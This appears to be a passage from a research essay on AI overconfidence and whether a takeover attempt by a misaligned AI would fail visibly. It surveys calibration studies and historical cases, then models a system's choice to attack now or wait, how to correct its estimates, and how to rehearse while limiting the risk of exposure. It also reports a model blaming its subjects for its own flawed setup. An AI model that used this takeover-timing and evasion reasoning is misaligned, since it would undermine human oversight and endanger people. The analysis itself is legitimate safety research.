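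AI systems can also lose confidence during a task whether or not they are succeeding. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through each task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed, so the decline doesn't suggest that Claude had noticed its mistakes. At the three-quarter point, its AUROC was only 0.52, barely better than chance.

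Comparing predictions from different models didn't expose the problem either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about success on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. Agreement between models was therefore a poor sign of accuracy, as it would be between analyses that share a flaw.

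These agents had only instructions to guide them. Training might work better. In an experiment by Finlay and colleagues, rewarding accurate confidence on maths problems greatly improved calibration on some other subjects.

### Self-knowledge and knowledge of AI in general

A model that predicts its own results well may be using information about itself, or only information about what AI systems usually do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a test to distinguish these possibilities, though it mostly concerns behaviour rather than success. In one part, they measured how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects, across a range of academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict those rates for itself and for "capable AI agents in general".

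They used nine sets of tests and nine models. They ran three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning. These three are more recent than the models in the programming studies. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means the predictions did not track the model's behaviour at all.

When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. When they saw the exact questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. With the same questions, their predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so asking a model about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking it about itself.

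The average of other models' predictions about themselves did even better, with a correlation of 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. A closer comparison takes one model's predictions about itself at a time. These had an average correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

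The larger frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller models at predicting their own success. On the four sets of tests that allowed a fair comparison, predictions from the exact questions had an average correlation of 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. When the models had only a description, the frontier models' advantage was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement with scale is still possible. Where the frontier models did improve, they also got better at predicting other models' success.

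One of the nine sets did measure success, by recording how many questions a model answered correctly in each academic subject. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 when models predicted their own scores and 0.40 when they predicted those of AI agents in general. Other models' actual scores predicted a model's scores much better, with a correlation of 0.83, because the same subjects are hard for most models. Only about 4% of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to individual models.

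A model may therefore need little self-knowledge to predict which ordinary tasks it will fail, as long as it has information about which tasks AI systems usually fail. That information is less useful to a model much more capable than its predecessors, or to one facing a task no AI system has tried.

These correlations measure whether a model can tell which situations will produce higher rates, but not whether its predicted rates are too high overall. Blandfort and Pawar looked at that separately and found a bias in the models' favour. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the test of academic subjects, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

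Models predicted their own behaviour better when given a record of their past results, but they had no special skill at interpreting their own records. When a model was shown how it had behaved in other situations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, reached 0.28 when predicting the same behaviour from the same records.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the particular kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. Developers who teach a system about its abilities this way might have to measure it again after each round of training.

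### Judging finished work in real jobs

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the newest models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which they count as failing the tasks.

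In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave them so little room to respond that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then treated the failures as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own set-up. This kind of mistake makes feedback much less useful, because a researcher who blames her subjects for her own error sees no reason to lower her confidence in her next experiment.

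In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, all fell short of its standard for employees.

A model that reviews its own work may also be biased towards it. Earlier research found that some language models rated their own writing more favourably than human judges did. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used training to change how well models recognised their own writing, and the models' preference for it changed too. This suggests that models favour their own work partly because they recognise it.

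The results for programming are more mixed. On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own fixes 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's fixes higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT may therefore have preferred its own fixes simply because they looked better. Both models were overconfident about each other's fixes as well as their own, so favouring their own work can't be the main reason for their overconfidence.

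Epoch's tests grade the quality of a model's work, not its stated probability of success, so they don't show how much Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would overestimate its chances on a new task. The newest models in Kaddour and colleagues' study were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Since then, models have become able to complete much longer tasks, and their confidence may have changed too.

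## Estimating the odds of something never tried before

Very able teams have badly misjudged the odds on first attempts, some too high and others too low. The programming agents in the last section overestimated their chances on tasks that resembled thousands of earlier ones. An AI system planning a takeover attempt would have no earlier attempts to learn from. The closest human comparisons are large technical projects that had to work, or at least avoid disaster, the first time.

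### Nuclear tests

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

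Accounts differ on how surprising this was. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives an estimated range of 4 to 8 megatons, which would mean the actual yield was almost twice the supposed maximum. But *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), cites a message from eleven days before the test in which the designers gave a maximum about as high as the actual yield. The scientist in charge of the test group had already used an even higher limit to decide how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved lives. If the official history is right, the designers' best guess was far too low, but the actual yield was roughly within their full range.

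The fallout forecast did more harm. The designers of Mike, the first large hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, expected 10 megatons and got 10.4. Planners had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship, but the fallout was puzzlingly light. They relied too heavily on this single precedent, deciding partly because of it that they could test Bravo without evacuating anyone. Bravo's fallout then overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the expected yield, because the cloud would still have been enormous.

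Some scientists were too pessimistic about the first atomic bomb. Carr (2021) recounts in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that the physicist Norman Ramsey supposedly bet at one point that it would yield nothing. The Trinity test of July 1945 yielded about 21 kilotons, according to *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026).

A much more serious question was whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the heat might start runaway fusion in the air, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Teller and two colleagues concluded that hot air would always lose energy to radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Where they lacked data, they assumed whatever made ignition more likely.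 They still wanted more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Far larger nuclear explosions since then have not ignited the atmosphere.

The ignition question was in one way easier than predicting Bravo's yield, because the physicists had to show only that losses exceeded gains. They could exaggerate every danger and still reach an answer. Bravo's designers needed the actual yield, and a planner who wants to know whether her chance of success is 40% or 90% likewise needs an accurate estimate.

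The physicists' success did not mean that anyone's probability was calibrated, either. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly regarded a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere as about the most he could accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The atmosphere would very probably have survived the test even if the true risk had been three in a thousand, so we can't tell from its survival which figure was better.

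### Rockets

After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers said about 1 in 100 and managers said about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. But of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24.

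The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, as Big Think notes. If the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. On the managers' figure, it would have been about one in a million.

Feynman thought the managers had mistaken past success for safety. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals on earlier flights, at worst to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three, although the design allowed for no erosion. A short run of successes can't justify extreme confidence. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle's 25th, and even if every flight had carried a 1 in 12 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 12%.

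Early estimates for the Apollo Moon landings were too pessimistic. Jones (2021) reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%. Another estimate implied that 30 astronauts would die for every three who came home. A fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts, but no Apollo astronaut died in space, and six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so.

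In an earlier paper, Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, traces the error to cautious failure rates for individual parts. If a rocket needs 1,000 parts to work and each is 99.7% reliable, the chance that all of them work is

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

or 5%. If each part is 99.99% reliable, the chance is about 90%. A small excess of caution about each part therefore produces extreme pessimism about the whole, and a small excess of confidence does the opposite.

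The Apollo story also needs some caution. NASA's own guide to risk assessment introduces it with "Legend has it". The programme also changed after the fire, when NASA began to focus far more on safety. An estimate made before that change might have been fair for the project as it was then.

### What famous cases leave out

Famous cases show that able people can make large errors, but not how often they do. Bravo is famous because it went wrong, while few people remember that the forecast for Mike was within 4% of the result. Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle* notes that in Bravo's test series, two bombs gave over twice their predicted yields, while another fell far short.

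Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, examined more systematically how much larger the risk in a new system was than the risk its engineers could have calculated from known dangers. For the shuttle, they used a later analysis that drew on everything NASA had learned, including from the two accidents. By that analysis, the risk on the first flight was 1 in 12, so even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was far too low for the early flights. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time.

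Benjamin and colleagues compared failure rates early and late in other rocket programmes. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. There was almost no difference for Delta, because its engineers had built it from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches.

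Nuclear power gave a similar result. The first full modern risk study predicted that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. The actual rate was about once in 5,000 years, or once in 2,000 if we count only the early period. Both actual rates are very rough because they are based on three accidents.

This evidence suggests that engineers tend to underestimate the risks of new systems, often by a factor of three to ten. But Benjamin and colleagues chose programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, which biases the factors upward. They also looked only for dangers that people had missed, so their method would not have found errors like Apollo's. Such factors also can't simply be applied to a takeover attempt. Multiplying a 1% risk of failure by five gives 5%, but multiplying a 40% risk by five gives an impossible 200%.

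### The most hopeful of many

In each of these cases, a single team made the errors. McCluskey worries that if there are several AI systems, the most overconfident may act first. This could happen even if the systems are not overconfident on average.

Suppose that ten systems each have a 20% chance of success. Each estimates its chance with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the most hopeful system's estimate averages

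20% + 1.54 × 15% ≈ 43%

That is more than double the true figure. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of systems and the size of their errors.

| Number of systems | Most hopeful estimate, errors of 15 points | Most hopeful estimate, errors of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 24% |
| 10 | 43% | 28% |
| 100 | 58% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 36% |

Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, so the group acts more often than its average judgement would support. If each system acts once its estimate reaches 50%, and errors are 15 points, a single system has a 2.3% chance of acting. The chance that at least one system acts is 21% with ten systems and 90% with a hundred.

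A system that picks the plan with the highest estimated chance of success is likely to pick one whose estimate is too high. This is called the optimizer's curse. If the system compares a hundred plans that each have a 20% chance, it might expect the one it picks to have about a 58% chance, depending on how large the errors in its estimates are. A more capable system can think of more plans, so unless it corrects for the curse, its extra ability may make it more overconfident about the plan it chooses.

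The effect would be weaker if the systems differed in strength, as real ones would, because a high estimate might then partly reflect a high chance of success. It would also be weaker if similar training made their errors overlap. If three-quarters of the variance in their errors were shared, the highest of ten estimates would average 32% instead of 43%. But when the shared error was upward, all ten estimates would be too high at once. The errors also may not average zero. The programming agents' estimates were too high on average, and the same bias here would raise every figure in the table.

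McCluskey's critic on LessWrong, who had raised the unilateralist's curse, expected training to weaken this selection. The right-hand column of the table shows how much that could help. With errors of 5 points, the highest of ten estimates is too high by only 8 points. But that would help only if training reduces errors about takeover attempts as well as ordinary tasks.

A system that knows about the curse can also correct for it, by moving each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind:

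corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

The corrected estimate is the average chance of success for all plans, plus k times the gap between the system's original estimate and that average. Here k = s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the plans' true chances and e is the standard deviation of the system's errors. Suppose plans have a 20% chance of working on average, s is 10 points, and the system's best plan looks 43% likely to work. If e is 15 points, k is 0.31 and the corrected estimate is 27%. If the system estimates e at only 5 points, k is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 38%.

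With the right numbers, the correction removes the bias that comes from a system choosing among its own plans. But the system needs to know the average, the spread and the size of its errors, and it would normally learn all three from a record of earlier attempts. It could also take rivals' inaction as evidence that they expect to fail, though they might be hiding their plans or waiting for other reasons.

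### Acting at 10%

A failed attempt may also be a deliberate gamble, as McCluskey's critic suggested. Suppose a system correctly estimates that it has a 10% chance of taking over now. Its chance will rise to 60% if it waits and remains in use, but its developers may replace it first.

Let success be worth 100 points to the system and failure 0, so that trying now is worth 10. If w is the chance that it survives long enough to try later, and r is what it thinks a future run by its replacement is worth, then

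value of waiting = w × 60 + (1 − w) × r

| Chance of surviving to try later | Replacement worth 0 | Replacement worth 5 | Replacement worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 10% | 6 | 10.5 | 24 |
| 50% | 30 | 32.5 | 40 |

The system does better by acting now wherever the value is below 10. With a 10% chance of surviving, it should still try if it sees no value in its replacement, but it should wait if it thinks the replacement will share even a little of what it wants.

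The answer also depends on how bad failure would be. If failing were 10 points worse than being replaced, perhaps because people would search for the system's copies and delete them, trying now would be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 point. The system would then wait in every case in the table.

A commenter on McCluskey's post suggested that AI systems might make a bargain across time, in which early systems hold back and a later one that succeeds gives weight to their goals. In the table, this would raise the value of being replaced, and therefore of waiting. McCluskey replied that he expected such cooperation to be harder to develop than good calibration, and so less likely among the early systems he had in mind.

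Overconfidence can delay an attempt as well as hasten it. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of surviving to try later, but it overrates its ability to stay useful and puts the chance at 30%. It will value waiting at 18 points instead of 3, and will probably lose its only opportunity. So even if we knew a system was overconfident, we couldn't predict its timing without knowing which abilities it overrated.

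### Making the unfamiliar familiar

A careful planner can make part of a first attempt familiar by testing it beforehand. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs did this extensively. As Carr describes, experiments in 1944 showed that one design, Thin Man, would go off before it was fully assembled, so they abandoned that design. They tested every component of another, Little Boy, and were confident enough to use it in war without a full-scale test.

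The Los Alamos scientists did not trust the more complex implosion bomb enough to use it without a test. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, explained that if the bomb were first tried over enemy territory and failed, the Americans would lose the element of surprise and might hand the enemy their nuclear material. So they tried it in a remote part of New Mexico first.

Rehearsals can mislead, however. In May 1945 the team blew up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive, with some radioactive material inside, to practise for Trinity. It went off a quarter of a second early and they lost some of the data, but the test helped them improve their instruments. Far more of the radioactive material rose into the air than they had predicted. Two days before Trinity, they set off a copy of the bomb without its plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real one would be too weak,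 but it worked.

Testing the parts of a plan is useful when failures come from single parts. Feynman preferred to test materials and components before building a whole engine, because faults are then cheaper to find and fix. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that such tests tend to miss failures caused by interactions between parts. In both shuttle accidents, a fault in one place damaged something else. In one, leaking gas reached the fuel tank, and in the other, loose foam hit a wing. Only tests of the complete system are likely to reveal such problems, and these tests are expensive.

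An AI system could practise many general skills, such as writing programs, predicting what people will say or planning in a simulated world. Some of its ordinary work would provide this practice. It might become well calibrated about the parts of a plan that depend on these skills, as McCluskey expects.

Human reactions to an open bid for power would be much harder to rehearse. People who answer a chatbot's questions aren't frightened, and they haven't had time to organise. A simulation can include frightened people, but they will behave as the system's own model predicts, so the simulation can't reveal what the model leaves out. Governments themselves may not know what they would do. If people learned of the rehearsal, they would change their defences, and its results would be out of date.

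Rival AI systems raise similar difficulties because they may hide their abilities or improve between the rehearsal and the attempt. Developers can also set up false opportunities to see what a system does, so a system that found a way past its controls couldn't be sure the way was real.

Realistic trials would also carry a risk of discovery. Suppose a system wanted to be 95% confident that an operation would work more than 90% of the time. It would need 29 successes in a row with no failures, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. If each trial carried a 2% risk of exposure, the chance of getting through all 29 unnoticed would be

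0.98^29 ≈ 0.56

or 56%. The system would have a 44% chance of being caught before the real attempt began. It could take fewer trials and accept more uncertainty, or use safer ones that resembled the real operation less.

### Visible failures or a long wait

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has used simple simulations to argue that people would probably see failed attacks by hostile AI systems before a successful one. In one simulation, a thousand such systems each guess how many years they need to prepare. They need ten, and their guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two. The earliest attack usually comes after about four years, far too soon to succeed. With only three systems, all of them would prepare for at least ten years only one time in eight.

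In another simulation, developers release better systems over five years. The preparation time that a system really needs falls from ten years to one, and the errors shrink too. In the median run, the first attack comes after 1.7 years, because the early systems are the worst judges and have a head start. According to the essay, the worst judges are also likely to be poor at carrying out an attack, so their failures might look ridiculous and lead people to dismiss the danger, though a series of attempts would probably convince them.

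The result depends on the assumptions. When releases were spread over 50 years and preparation time fell from 100 years to one, later systems overtook the early ones while they were still preparing, and the first attack succeeded. When preparation time started at 70 years instead, the first attack was again premature. All the systems were also hostile and willing to act on their own estimates. If few systems are hostile, there will be fewer warnings, and a very rapid rise in ability could leave no time for any.

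Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system able to take over to avoid such mistakes. The selection example partly supports them, because a cautious threshold makes premature attempts much less likely. If each system has a 20% chance of success, estimates that chance with a standard deviation of 15 points, and acts only when its estimate is above 90%, it would have to overestimate by almost five standard deviations before acting. If the errors follow a bell curve, a thousand such systems would have only about a 0.15% chance of producing even one premature attempt.

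But a bell curve may understate how common such large errors are, as it did for the scientific measurements that Bailey compared. If such errors were a thousand times as common as the curve predicts, the chance of a premature attempt would be about 1.5% among ten systems and 78% among a thousand. The case for waiting is therefore good with a few cautious systems, but much weaker with many, or when some of them expect to be replaced soon.

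Seeing no failed attempts is reassuring only about some kinds of system. Suppose current systems are equally likely to be harmless, hostile and hasty, or hostile and patient, and there is an 80% chance that hasty ones would have made a visible attempt by now. After seeing none, we should lower the probability of hasty systems from 33% to 9%. The other two possibilities each rise to about 45%, and the lack of attempts doesn't help us choose between them.
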